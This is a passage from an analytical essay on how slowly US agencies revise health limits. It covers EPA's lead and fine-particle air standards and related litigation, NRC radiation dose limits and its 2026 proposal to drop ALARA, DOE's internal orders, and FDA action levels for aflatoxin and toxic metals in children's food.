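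More recent work suggests that agencies choose some of the delay. Potter (*Bending the Rules*, 2019) analysed the timing of thousands of rules and found that agencies slow down when the president, Congress or the courts look hostile and speed up when they look friendly. The 2024 particle rule fits this pattern. Under a special procedure, Congress can overturn a recent rule by a simple majority vote if the president agrees. A new Congress can also use the procedure on rules from roughly the last five months of the old one. EPA finished its rule in early 2024, too early for the Congress elected that November to use the procedure on it.

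### The five-year duty and the record

EPA set its first lead standard, 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, in 1978, after a court ordered it to regulate lead. It wanted the average child to have no more than 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and attributed 12 of those to sources other than air, such as food and dust, which left 3 for air. EPA estimated that each microgram per cubic metre in the air added about 2 micrograms per decilitre to a child's blood level, so it set the limit at 3 / 2 = 1.5.

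Toxicologists soon found harm at much lower blood lead levels. EPA reviewed the evidence in the 1980s, and in 1990 its staff suggested considering limits as low as 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter of air, but the agency never proposed a change. EPA lists no new lead standard between 1978 and 2008, although the Act called for six reviews in that period.

The 2008 limit for lead was 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, a tenth of the old one. By then EPA was estimating the loss in children's IQ. It assumed that each microgram per cubic metre in the air adds 7 micrograms per decilitre to a child's blood, and that each of those lowers IQ by 1.75 points. A limit of 0.15 therefore corresponds to a loss of 0.15 × 7 × 1.75, or about 1.8 points, among the most exposed children. The Administrator had decided that the loss should not exceed 2 points, which was a judgement about accepted risk. The new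 limit also reflected two scientific changes, a higher estimate of how much airborne lead reaches the blood and evidence of harm at lower doses.

Keeping the old standard for thirty years did less harm than might be expected. Refiners took lead out of petrol, largely because of separate EPA rules, and the amount of lead in American air fell by more than 90%. Levels in most of the country were soon far below the limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, so the outdated limit mattered mainly to people who lived near smelters and battery recyclers.

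EPA has reviewed fine particles more often, though seldom on time.

| Decision | Limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Years since the previous completed review | Did a court set the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, 2008 | 1.5 cut to 0.15 | 30 | Yes |
| PM2.5, 1997 | First annual limit, 15 | 10 (an earlier standard for larger particles) | Yes |
| PM2.5, 2006 | Kept at 15 | 9 | Yes |
| PM2.5, 2012 | 15 cut to 12 | 6 | Yes |
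| PM2.5, 2020 | Kept at 12 | 8 | No |
| PM2.5, 2024 | 12 cut to 9 | 3 | No |

Only the 2024 decision came within five years, and it was not a scheduled review. Even so, EPA cut the annual particle limit twice in 27 years, while Congress did not change the Clean Air Act's permit triggers. Keeping a number can also be a proper use of the review duty, because EPA has to defend that decision with evidence. In 2006 the duty required EPA to decide on the annual limit, and EPA kept it at 15 although CASAC had advised 13 to 14. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in 2009 because EPA had not adequately explained it, and that ruling led to the 2012 cut.

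Companies that want fewer revisions have lobbied against the duty to review the standards as well as against particular limits. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to lengthen the review period to ten years, but the Senate did not take it up.

### Suing over a missed deadline

EPA faces no automatic penalty for missing a deadline, but section 304 of the Act lets anyone who gives 60 days' notice sue the Administrator for failing to do something the law requires. These cases are usually easy to win, because the statute sets the date and EPA can't deny that it has passed. The judge then sets a new date, or the two sides agree on one.

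The lead standard changed because of such a suit. In 2004 an environmental group in Missouri, where a large lead smelter was operating, sued EPA over the overdue review. In 2005 a judge ordered the agency to finish by September 2008. EPA got an extension to 15 October and signed the new standard that day. Lawsuits also set the dates of the 1997, 2006 and 2012 particle decisions.

A judge in a deadline suit can order EPA to decide but can't tell it what to decide, as the 2006 decision to keep the limit at 15 illustrates. Business groups nevertheless complain of "sue and settle", in which a friendly agency lets activists set its agenda through a settlement. In *Environmental Litigation* (2014), GAO found that nine of the 32 major rules EPA issued over five years followed settlements of deadline suits, all under the Clean Air Act. The settlements set schedules for work the law already required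 and did not dictate the rules' content. They can still change EPA's priorities, because staff working to a court deadline aren't available for other work.

The review duty would probably have achieved much less without these suits. EPA missed the lead deadline for more than two decades without consequence, then finished the review within about four years of being sued. Enforcement depends on someone caring enough to sue, which nobody did for most of that period.

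### *Kentucky v. EPA*

The lawsuit over the 2024 particle standard became a test of whether an administration can remove a standard without going through the procedure used to set it. Twenty-five states and a group of trade associations asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the new limit. They said EPA had skipped the "thorough review", ignored costs, and had too little evidence for a limit of 9 µg/m³. Sixteen other states joined the case to defend the rule, and EPA defended it in a brief filed that August (EPA 2024). The judges heard argument on 16 December 2024, five weeks before President Trump returned to office.

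In February 2025 EPA's new leadership asked the court to wait while it reconsidered the rule. It obtained three extensions and twice said it intended to replace the rule through a new rulemaking. In November 2025 it asked the court to vacate (cancel) the rule, which would have brought back the limit of 12. According to Newsday, EPA told the court that it "now confesses error", and planned to propose its own standard early the next year. In the court case, however, it called any future rulemaking "irrelevant".

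E&E News' *EPA to scrap lifesaving soot pollution limit* reported that EPA wanted the court to vacate the 2024 soot limit before 7 February 2026, when the law required the agency to name the areas that failed to meet it. Vacating the limit would also have spared EPA from building a scientific case for a higher one. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees the request as part of a wider pattern in which the administration asks courts to cancel its predecessor's policies and so avoids notice and comment.

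In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), decided unanimously on 26 June, the D.C. Circuit refused the request and upheld the limit of 9. The main dispute concerned two sentences in the Act. The first requires EPA to complete a "thorough review" every five years and revise its standards as appropriate. The second allows it to "review and revise" the science documents or issue new standards "earlier or more frequently than required under this paragraph". EPA admitted that its 2022 supplement had not been a thorough review. The challengers, now supported by EPA, argued that the second sentence changes only the timing, so an early revision needs the same full review as a scheduled one.

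The judges disagreed for three reasons. First, EPA's power to revise comes from a different provision, from 1970, under which standards "may be revised in the same manner as promulgated". Congress added the five-year duty in 1977 to force EPA to act, and nothing suggests that it meant to remove EPA's existing power. Second, the word "thorough" appears only in the first sentence, and courts presume that such differences are deliberate. Third, EPA could not respond promptly to important new studies if it had to review all the science before every early change. EPA's change of mind about its own powers didn't help the challengers much, because *Chevron* deference had ended in 2024.

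EPA and the challengers also argued that the agency must consider cost when it decides whether to reopen a standard early, even if it can't do so when choosing the number. The court rejected this as a way around the 2001 Supreme Court ruling, since cost would influence the result just as much at the earlier stage. In 2024, under a presidential order that requires such estimates, EPA had put the costs in 2032 at about $590 million and the health benefits at up to $46 billion, including as many as 4,500 early deaths avoided. The law did not allow the Administrator to rely on either figure.

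The judges deferred to EPA's 2024 judgement of the scientific evidence, noting that CASAC had unanimously found 12 inadequate. Sceptics could discount that unanimity because the Biden administration had dismissed the previous committee in 2021 and appointed most of the new one. Two members had served on both committees, however, and one of them had supported 12 in the earlier review but changed position after seeing the newer studies. That change is better evidence that the science had changed than the new appointees' votes, though it is only one person. The court added that 9 was not the only limit EPA could reasonably have chosen.

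The states and the trade associations petitioned the Supreme Court on 28 August 2026. The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues that the ruling makes the five-year review an "empty formality", because any new Administrator can now undo its result with a narrower review. It says that little had changed since 2020, as EPA's supplement contained only two new studies based on ground monitors, one of which reported an average below 12, and the agency simply gave less weight to the same uncertainties. The states also doubt that the courts would catch a bad decision, saying that the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a tighter health standard because EPA's reasoning was poor.

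The petition's strongest argument may be its reading of the text. The phrase "under this paragraph" does connect the two sentences, and it would be odd for Congress to require a thorough review on schedule and a lesser one at any other time. But the lesser review must still satisfy the health test, go through notice and comment, and hold up in court. EPA also can't use early revisions to avoid the thorough review, which is still due every five years.

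The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which leads the trade associations, still listed the case as pending in late November. By then the federal government had filed a brief supporting the challengers, so EPA was asking the Supreme Court to rule against EPA itself. The Court had not said whether it would take the case.

### Delay and protection

The history of the particle standard supports the complaint that the procedure prolongs people's exposure to harm. EPA said in June 2021 that the limit might not protect health, but a new one did not take effect until May 2024. EPA then has to designate the areas that fail the new limit. States have 18 months to write plans for those areas, which have about six years from designation to comply.

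But much of the delay in tightening the standard was a choice. The limit stayed at 12 in 2020 because the Administrator decided to keep it after going through the full procedure, although some CASAC members wanted it lower. A shorter procedure would have let that Administrator reach the same decision sooner. The next Administrator probably saved a year or more by revising the standard early, without a thorough review. The procedure can fairly be blamed for most of the 35 months, and for part of the eight years the previous review took.

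The same procedure protected the new limit after 2025. The limit was still 9 when the D.C. Circuit ruled, 17 months into an administration that opposed it. To change it by rule, EPA would have had to explain, without mentioning cost, why air that its own scientists and advisers had found harmful was now safe enough. EPA dropped the promised rulemaking and went to the court instead, which suggests that it expected this to be difficult, or at least slow. The limit would have very little protection if one Administrator could cancel it by agreeing with the people suing over it.

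EPA could still delay the limit's effects, and it missed the February 2026 deadline for designations. Ten days later a group of states and cities sent the required notice that they intended to sue (California Air Resources Board, *Notice of Intent to File Suit*, 2026), and in April they and several health groups sued. Guillén (2026) reported in *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations* that a federal judge had ordered EPA to act by early February 2027, which limited a previously open-ended delay to about a year. EPA announced its intended designations on 2 October 2026 (EPA, *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*).

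As the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General complains, companies applying for construction permits have had to meet the new limit since 2024, even before the designations. The petition also notes that average concentrations of fine particles fell by 43% in the first two decades of the century, to 7.6, and that EPA attributes 44% of the remaining emissions to wildland fires. Because a state can't do much about smoke from a fire elsewhere, the Act lets states ask EPA to disregard readings from exceptional events when it enforces the standard, but the states say those requests are expensive to prepare.

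The ruling on early revisions applies to any administration. Brittany Pemberton, a lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026), pointed out that the current EPA wanted to reconsider the particle standard and now knows it can do so without a thorough review. It could publish a short supplement of its own, consult a CASAC it has appointed, and propose a limit of 10 or 12. EPA has loosened a standard before. In 1979 it raised the ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the change two years later.

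Loosening the standard would still be harder than tightening it. The Administrator would have to answer the 2024 findings, and anyone who sued could cite EPA's reasons for choosing 9. If EPA relaxes a health standard, a 1990 provision also requires it to keep controls at least as strict in areas that had not yet met the old one. Companies in the most polluted places would therefore gain less than the higher limit alone would allow.

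If the challengers win in the Supreme Court, the limit of 12 would probably return at once, which is what EPA wants. Every later change, up or down, would also need a thorough review first. An administration that later wanted a limit of 9 would have to start again with a full science assessment, and the last scheduled review of particles took eight years.

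## Agency rules without a review deadline: radiation dose limits

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material in the United States. It sets radiation limits by agency rule, as EPA does for air quality, but no statute requires the NRC to review them on a schedule. Someone who thinks the limits are out of date can petition the NRC to change them, but can't sue it for missing a review deadline. The main limits date from 1991.

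American law measures radiation dose in rem, a unit that accounts for how much harm each type of radiation does to the body. Most other countries use the sievert, which equals 100 rem. A worker at a licensed site may receive up to 5 rem a year, and a member of the public up to 100 millirem (0.1 rem). The limits don't count natural radiation, which gives the average American about 300 millirem a year.

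### Risk in proportion to dose

High doses of radiation damage tissue in predictable ways. This damage does not occur below a certain dose, so a regulator can set a limit under that dose. For cancer, however, a larger dose increases the probability rather than the severity, and the NRC assumes that the probability rises in direct proportion to dose, starting from zero. This linear no-threshold (LNT) model uses the same formula, R = q × d, as the limits for chemical carcinogens.

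Estimates of the risk of fatal cancer per rem come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose recommendations most countries follow. NRC's *Additional Background Materials*, a staff paper from about 2001, gives the ICRP's 1990 figures as 4 fatal cancers per 10,000 workers per rem, and 5 per 10,000 for the general population. A year at the worker limit of 5 rem therefore carries a risk of 5 × 0.0004, or one in 500. A year at the public limit of 0.1 rem carries a risk of one in 20,000, which is 50 times the lifetime risk that FDA wanted to ignore in cosmetic dyes.

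In addition to the dose limits, the NRC's rules include a requirement with no number attached, that licensees keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This means reducing doses below the limits wherever the reduction is worth its cost and trouble. ALARA follows from the LNT model, because if every dose carries some risk, every reduction has some benefit.

Nobody has been able to check the LNT model directly at the doses that most people receive. The NRC notes in its 2026 proposal that about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. If a million people each received 100 millirem, the model would predict 50 deaths in addition to the roughly 200,000 expected without the exposure, a total that typically varies by about 400 by chance. At 10 rem each, it would predict 5,000 extra deaths, which a good study could detect. Craig Little of the Health Physics Society says there is good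 data down to about 10 rem and almost none below that (quoted in Zhang 2026, *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements*).

### The 1991 revision

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the first version of these rules in 1957. The ICRP overhauled its recommendations in January 1977. On 20 March 1980 the NRC asked in an advance notice what it should change in response (Taylor 1990, *Transmittal of Revised Part 20*). The NRC published a proposal on 9 January 1986 and received more than 800 sets of comments.

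The commissioners approved the final rule by four votes to none on 13 December 1990 (Chilk 1990, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC published it on 21 May 1991, and it took effect 30 days later. The revision therefore took 11 years and three months, nearly three times the average GAO found for significant rules.

The NRC at first let licensees defer compliance until January 1993. It later gave them another year, according to its *Minor Corrections, Clarifying Changes, and a Minor Policy Change* (1998), so the new rule became mandatory on 1 January 1994. That was almost 17 years after the recommendations it was based on.

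The NRC developed its rule alongside new presidential guidance on radiation protection for workers, which probably explains some of the delay. Federal agencies generally follow such guidance. EPA published a draft in 1981, and President Reagan approved the guidance in 1987. The rule also covered much more than the dose limits. Merwin, Maclellan and colleagues (1988), in *Regulatory Analysis for the Revision of 10 CFR Part 20*, estimated that it would cost licensees over $170 million. More than half of that came from a requirement to add the dose from radioactive material inside the body to the dose from outside it.

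The public limit fell from 500 millirem to 100. The ICRP made 100 its main recommendation only in 1985, after the NRC had started its revision, so the slow procedure let the NRC adopt the newer number. For workers, the old rule allowed a lifetime total of 5 rem for each year of age over 18, and someone with a low total could receive more than 5 rem in a single year. The new rule dropped that formula, as NRC (1991) explained in its answers to comments, and capped each year's dose.

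The worker limit was already less strict than the international recommendation when it took effect. In November 1990 the ICRP agreed to reduce its limit from 5 rem a year to an average of 2 rem a year over five years, with no more than 5 rem in any one year. The NRC knew that new recommendations were coming, but in a July 1990 memo the commissioners chose to go ahead with the planned limits instead of waiting (NRC, *Revision of 10 CFR Part 20*, 1990).

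The ICRP lowered its limit after new analysis of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors raised the estimated danger of radiation. Its figure for the risk of fatal cancer per rem rose from 1.25 in 10,000 in 1977 to 4 in 10,000 for workers in 1990, a 3.2-fold increase. Keeping the accepted risk the same would have required cutting the limit from 5 rem to about 1.6 rem (5 / 3.2), close to the 2 rem the ICRP chose. The NRC stayed at 5 rem, which allowed a risk about three times as high as the 1977 estimate had implied.

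### Attempts to lower and raise the limits

The staff paper from about 2001 gives several reasons why American limits lag behind the ICRP's. Revising the rules after every ICRP report would burden licensees without enough benefit, and the presidential guidance would have to change first. The NRC also has a backfit rule, under which it must show that any new requirement for existing reactors brings a proportionate gain in safety. That rule makes it harder to tighten a limit than to relax one, which is the opposite of how air law works.

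The ICRP issued its next full set of recommendations in 2007 and left its dose limits unchanged. In 2008, NRC staff proposed aligning American rules with those recommendations. In 2012, the staff asked the commissioners for permission to prepare the case for a lower worker dose limit. The commissioners refused but let the staff work on updating the methods for calculating dose.

The NRC's advance notice in July 2014 drew 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the revision, largely because the writers doubted the safety benefits would justify the costs. The agency dropped the project in December 2016 as part of a wider review of its priorities, and said the existing rules still gave adequate protection.

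The limit for the lens of the eye has also stayed the same despite new evidence, at 15 rem a year. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a body chartered by Congress, recommended 5 rem in 2016 because researchers had found cataracts at lower doses than expected. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC calls these findings preliminary and notes that 15 rem is less than half of the ICRP's new estimate of the threshold for cataracts, 50 rad (equivalent here to 50 rem). But the ICRP's estimate is for the total dose a person accumulates, and a worker who received the maximum dose every year would pass it in the fourth year.

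In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the LNT model, based mainly on hormesis, the theory that low doses of radiation are good for people. The petitioners proposed doubling the worker limit to 10 rem, raising the public limit to the same level, and ending both ALARA and the lower limits for children and pregnant women. Of the 635 people and organisations that commented, 535 opposed dropping the model, according to *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* (Campbell, Jochim and Noble, 2026).

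The NRC denied the petitions on 17 August 2021, six and a half years after receiving them. It found no compelling evidence for hormesis and said that no authoritative scientific body supported using it in regulation. It also rejected the complaint that ALARA requires the lowest possible dose, because licensees have to take only reasonable measures.

### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 proposal

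On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and directed the NRC to rewrite its rules. Trump wrote in the order that the LNT model and ALARA lacked "sound scientific basis", and told the NRC to reconsider both and to consider "determinate" limits. If the NRC relied entirely on such limits, a licensee would mostly have to show that doses were below a fixed number, without working to reduce them further.

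The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it on 15 July, with comments due by 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*. The NRC kept the linear model after finding "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It rejected a purely determinate system because scientists have not established a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis concluding that such a threshold, if it exists, is no higher than 1 rem, well under the 5 rem limit for workers. Even a proven threshold might not have justified raising that limit.

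The proposal would remove ALARA from all NRC rules and guidance. The NRC argues that licensees and inspectors have stopped asking whether a dose reduction is reasonable, and that companies often spend far more to avoid a rem than the NRC's benchmark value for avoiding it. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, makes the same complaint about current practice but wants ALARA applied as originally intended. The NRC considered clarifying ALARA instead but decided that this would not solve the problem for long.

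In its place, licensees would follow a "graded approach", with stricter precautions as doses approach the limit. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, gives examples from existing rules: workers need training if they may receive more than 0.1 rem a year, and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem. Licensees could also decline to reduce a dose if doing so cost too much, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cutoff. At the ICRP's 1990 risk estimates, that is $10 million to $13 million per cancer death avoided. A fixed price per rem relies on the LNT model's assumption that a rem does the same harm whether one person receives it or a thousand people share it.

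The NRC's proposal would put many of the details, including suitable dose levels for further precautions, in non-binding guidance. It would replace the existing binding duty, which has no number, with another binding duty whose numbers are largely in that guidance. The NRC took public comments on the first version of the guidance, but it could change the numbers later without the full rulemaking procedure.

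The NRC's proposal would keep the main radiation dose limits at their current values but make them more flexible. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged" (NRC, 2026), but workers could exceed some annual limits under a planned extension if their doses stayed within a limit covering several years, and licensees could apply for higher public limits case by case.

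The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical reason to change how the NRC uses either LNT or ALARA. Its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, objected in March that the NRC was skipping the "regulatory basis", an evidence review it normally prepares before a major rule. He thinks this will make the rule vulnerable in court. Campbell and colleagues, who are lawyers, also expect vigorous litigation and note that in 1992 Congress revoked an earlier NRC policy of exempting very low doses.

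The NRC's 2021 decision may be awkward for it in such a case. In that decision, the NRC defended ALARA as a requirement to be reasonable, and it concedes in the new proposal that this description is still accurate. An agency can change its mind, but it has to explain why, and the NRC's explanation is mostly about how people apply ALARA. The NRC also justifies the proposal largely by cost, but the estimated savings are modest, at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, although the NRC says it could not quantify everything.

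It is uncertain whether doses would rise without ALARA. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that the NRC expects its remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses down. Nieh expects little change at existing reactors. New designs could change more, because a developer who doesn't have to apply ALARA may be able to use less shielding from the start.

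In March, NRC officials planned to issue final rules in November 2026. The radiation proposal came out two and a half months late, and the NRC was still preparing the final version in late August, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). The NRC appears not to have issued the final version by early December, so ALARA remains binding on its licensees.

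### The Energy Department's internal orders

The Department of Energy (DOE) regulates radiation at its own sites, including the national laboratories and former weapons plants, and at some reactors that companies are testing under its authority. The executive order did not direct DOE to drop ALARA, but journalists reported in January 2026 that the department had done so. A DOE spokesperson denied this on 16 January, saying that ALARA standards "have not been removed or modified" (Exchange Monitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*). The confusion arose because several texts were involved.

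| DOE text | Type | What happened to ALARA |
|---|---|---|
| Order 458.1A of the Office of Nuclear Energy, November 2025 | Internal order for facilities that this office authorises | No longer among the order's objectives |
| Secretary's memo, 9 January 2026 | Instruction to staff | Calls for its removal from all DOE orders and rules |
| Order 458.1 | Internal order for the rest of the department | Still among the objectives in the version that replaced the 2020 text |
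| 10 CFR 835 | Agency rule protecting DOE workers | Stays until DOE completes a rulemaking |

The clearest change is in DOE's *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment* (2025), which applies in place of the department-wide order of the same name. The new order keeps the public limit of 100 millirem but drops the older order's aim of keeping public exposure as low as reasonably achievable. DOE made the change without a public proposal, and reportedly shared the new orders with nuclear companies before publishing them.

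Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled the memo in January. It gave the change "high" urgency for companies in DOE's reactor pilot programmes, according to *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026). But a draft quoted in *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* (NukeWatch, 2025) would change the worker rule only "upon completion of the rulemaking process". The department-wide order also seems to have remained in place for some time. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the orders that bind that national laboratory, was updated in August 2026 and still includes it.

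DOE's new radiation order was in place six months after the executive order, while the NRC took nearly 14 months to publish a proposal. DOE could act quickly because an internal order needs no notice and comment. The order binds the companies that run DOE's facilities through their contracts, so it has more force than guidance but is about as easy to change. DOE does use notice and comment for its published rules. In January 2026, *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026) opened a separate safety rule to public comment.

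Moving this quickly creates problems for the companies it was meant to help. DOE may not require a pilot reactor to meet ALARA, but its developer needs an NRC licence to sell power commercially, and the NRC still requires ALARA. Campbell and colleagues add that a design that doesn't follow ALARA could be hard to sell in countries that keep the principle.

### Procedure or evidence

Slow procedure seems to be only part of the reason the limits are so old. The 1991 revision took 11 years, which gives the agency good reason not to start another, especially if it must also wait for presidential guidance and satisfy the backfit rule. But the commissioners turned down a lower worker limit in 2012 before any rulemaking on it had begun. Opponents of the 2014 project complained about the cost of complying with new rules, which would have been the same under a shorter procedure.

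The 2026 proposal better shows why the limits have not gone up. The NRC was already rewriting the rule at the request of a president who wanted fewer restrictions, so raising the limits would have added little procedural work. It kept them because it could not find the evidence to support a change. Procedure still mattered, because the NRC would have had to defend a higher limit in court despite its own finding that no safe dose is known.

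Lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for why the worker limit has not come down, because the ICRP's estimate of the risk had more than tripled and most other countries had adopted or planned to adopt the lower limit. The NRC judged that the benefit of lowering the limit did not justify the cost. ALARA made this judgment easier to defend because it was supposed to keep doses well below 5 rem. The ICRP had argued in 1987 that the limits should matter little where people practise ALARA, but it changed its position in 1990.

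If the NRC removes ALARA, protection will depend more on the 1991 worker limit, and the case for lowering that limit will be stronger. A review duty like EPA's would require the NRC to explain every few years why 5 rem is still right when the ICRP recommends 2. Without such a duty, the NRC was able to end its last attempt to update the rules by giving it a lower priority.

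## Guidance and policy statements: food action levels and nuclear safety goals

The NRC's plan to put dose levels for extra precautions into guidance has precedents at FDA and at the NRC itself. FDA has controlled most poisons in food through guidance for more than half a century. The NRC issued safety goals for reactors in a policy statement in 1986 and still uses them. Another NRC policy statement, on very small radiation doses, lasted little more than two years.

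### Tolerances and action levels

Producers cannot keep some poisons out of food entirely. Moulds grow on corn in hot, dry summers, and carrots take up cadmium from the soil. For such contaminants, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 provides for a binding limit called a tolerance. Food that exceeds a tolerance is illegal to sell, and in court FDA has to prove only that the food exceeded the limit.

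To set a tolerance, FDA must follow a slower procedure than notice and comment. After it publishes its decision, anyone the decision would hurt can object and ask for a hearing much like a trial, with witnesses, cross-examination and a presiding judge. If the objection raises a genuine dispute about the facts, FDA has to hold the hearing and base its final decision on the hearing record. FDA used this procedure to set the minimum peanut content of peanut butter, which took from 1959 to 1968.

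FDA has set food tolerances for only one group of contaminants, the industrial chemicals called PCBs. In April 1977 it proposed to cut the limit for PCBs in fish from 5 parts per million to 2. The fishing industry objected and asked for a hearing. The new limit took effect in August 1984, more than seven years after the proposal.

An action level is a concentration at which FDA says it may act against a food. FDA can issue one without a hearing because it isn't binding. But in court, FDA has to prove that the contaminated food may harm people, and showing that the food exceeded the action level isn't enough. Under FDA's rules, an action level is appropriate when the right number may soon change, for instance because of new technology. If FDA followed that reasoning consistently, it would revise action levels often.

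### Aflatoxin in court

Aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer, is the best-known test of how hard action levels are to revise. FDA set its action level at 20 parts per billion in 1969. In 1974 it proposed a binding tolerance of 15 parts per billion for peanut products but never completed it. The action level for corn, peanuts and most other human food is still 20 parts per billion.

The Community Nutrition Institute, a consumer group, and several allies sued FDA in 1980 over the level for corn. They argued that FDA had to set a tolerance because, under the Act, the agency "shall promulgate regulations" limiting an unavoidable poison. Judge Starr, writing for the D.C. Circuit in 1985, agreed. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that for nearly 50 years FDA had read the Act as letting it choose between setting a tolerance and prosecuting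 individual sellers of harmful food.

The Supreme Court sided with FDA in *Young v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1986). The Act requires the responsible official to issue regulations "to such extent as he finds necessary" to protect health. That phrase could describe how strict a limit must be or whether FDA needs to set one at all. The Court found it ambiguous and deferred to FDA, which read it the second way. When the Court later ended *Chevron* deference, it left such earlier rulings in place, so FDA can probably keep using action levels.

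The case then went back to the D.C. Circuit, which had to decide a second question, whether FDA could issue the level without notice and comment. Agencies may skip that procedure for statements of policy but not for binding rules. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the court held that FDA's language and conduct had made the level binding. FDA's rules described an action level as the point at which food "will be deemed to be adulterated", and required producers to get an exemption to sell food above it. FDA also told South Carolina's agriculture department by telegram that it would consider certain shipments over 20 parts per billion adulterated and subject to condemnation.

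The judges acknowledged that the level didn't fully bind farmers, since FDA would still have to prove in court that their corn was harmful. But they thought FDA had bound itself. Its lawyer conceded at the hearing that prosecuting someone for corn below 20 parts per billion would be very hard to justify. Producers below that level were therefore safe from prosecution in practice, which is much of what a binding limit provides.

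Starr dissented this time. He argued that the test should be whether a text has the force of law when the agency later tries to enforce it, and that an action level plainly does not. His test is easier to apply, because a lawyer can look up what FDA has to prove. The majority's test better identifies numbers that everyone obeys, but an agency may not find out that its guidance is binding until it loses in court. The D.C. Circuit (2003) also applied the majority's approach to EPA, striking down a directive against considering certain studies on human volunteers in pesticide assessments because it was a binding rule issued without public comment.

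The 1987 ruling invalidated FDA's aflatoxin level, but the judges called their holding narrow and said FDA could keep using action levels if it stopped treating them as binding. In an earlier case, the same court had found the choice between "will" and "may" decisive. FDA followed the court's advice and now says it "may" regard food that reaches an action level as adulterated. Its *Action Levels for Aflatoxins in Animal Feeds* cites a May 1990 notice for the principle that the levels don't bind the courts, the industry or FDA, and adds that FDA may sometimes act against food below them.

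The lawsuit led FDA to change the wording but not the number. FDA could revise such levels when it wanted to, and did so around the same time. By 1990 it had raised the aflatoxin level for some animal feed, to as much as 300 parts per billion for beef cattle in their last months of fattening, because these animals tolerate more of the toxin.

It is hard to say whether 20 parts per billion is still the right level for people. The European Union allows only 4 in most cereals, so a stricter limit is possible, though in a bad year it could make a large part of an American corn harvest unsaleable. In some bad years, FDA has let farmers blend contaminated corn with clean corn. It admitted in the lawsuit that the blend is legally adulterated, and the D.C. Circuit held that the agency may choose not to prosecute.

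### Lead, arsenic and cadmium in children's food

Under rules it adopted in 2000, FDA now publishes important action levels and other significant guidance as drafts for comment before issuing final versions. It doesn't have to answer the comments as thoroughly as it would in a rulemaking. The four levels below still took very different lengths of time.

| Action level | Draft | Final | Time taken |
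|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic arsenic in apple juice, 10 parts per billion | July 2013 | June 2023 | Nearly 10 years |
| Inorganic arsenic in infant rice cereal, 100 parts per billion | April 2016 | August 2020 | 4 years 4 months |
| Lead in baby food, 10 or 20 parts per billion | January 2023 | January 2025 | Just under 2 years |
| Cadmium in baby food, 10 to 45 parts per billion | October 2026 | Not yet final | – |

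FDA spent longer on apple juice than EPA spent on any of its last three decisions on fine particles, although EPA had to build a record that could survive a lawsuit. FDA's draft figure for apple juice, which matched EPA's limit for drinking water, did not change in those ten years. FDA has also been slow to finalise its draft levels for lead in juice. FoodNavigator's *FDA sets 'achievable' lead levels for baby food* (2025) dates them to April 2022, and they were still not final when FDA issued the baby-food levels in January 2025.

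FDA can move faster, as it did with lead levels for baby food. In 2021 it started Closer to Zero, a programme to reduce toxic metals in young children's food in repeated steps. It published the draft lead levels on 25 January 2023 and announced the final ones on 7 January 2025. In between it added 594 samples to its data, for a total of 1,452, but according to *FDA Acts on Final Action Levels for Lead in Baby Food* (Trigg and Lenz, 2025), the levels stayed the same.

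FDA explains its method in *Action Levels for Lead in Processed Food Intended for Babies* (2025). It knows of no safe dose of lead for children, so its benchmark is the blood lead level at which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends action, 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. FDA estimates that a daily intake of about 22 micrograms would produce this level in a child, and divides by ten for safety to get 2.2 micrograms a day. The highest acceptable concentration in a food is then L = 2.2 / c, where c is the kilograms of it a child eats each day. For a child who eats 200 grams of purée a day, L is 2.2 / 0.2, or 11 micrograms per kilogram (11 parts per billion).

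The CDC's value of 3.5 is the level that 97.5% of young American children are below, so it will fall as children's exposure falls, even if scientists learn nothing new about lead. FDA's benchmark has already fallen, from 3 micrograms a day in 2018 to 2.2 in 2022. FDA says it intends to revisit the action levels if the CDC changes its value again, which is sensible, but no one could force it to.

FDA also wants manufacturers to be able to meet the levels, so it considers what they already achieve. For foods with little lead, it aims for a level that about 90% to 95% of samples fall below. The level of 20 for carrots and sweet potatoes fits this, since 10% of samples had 20.9 or more. The level of 10 for fruit is much looser, because 95% of fruit samples had no more than 4.1. FDA set only a few different levels for simplicity, so a fruit purée could contain more than twice as much lead as nearly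 all its competitors and still pass.
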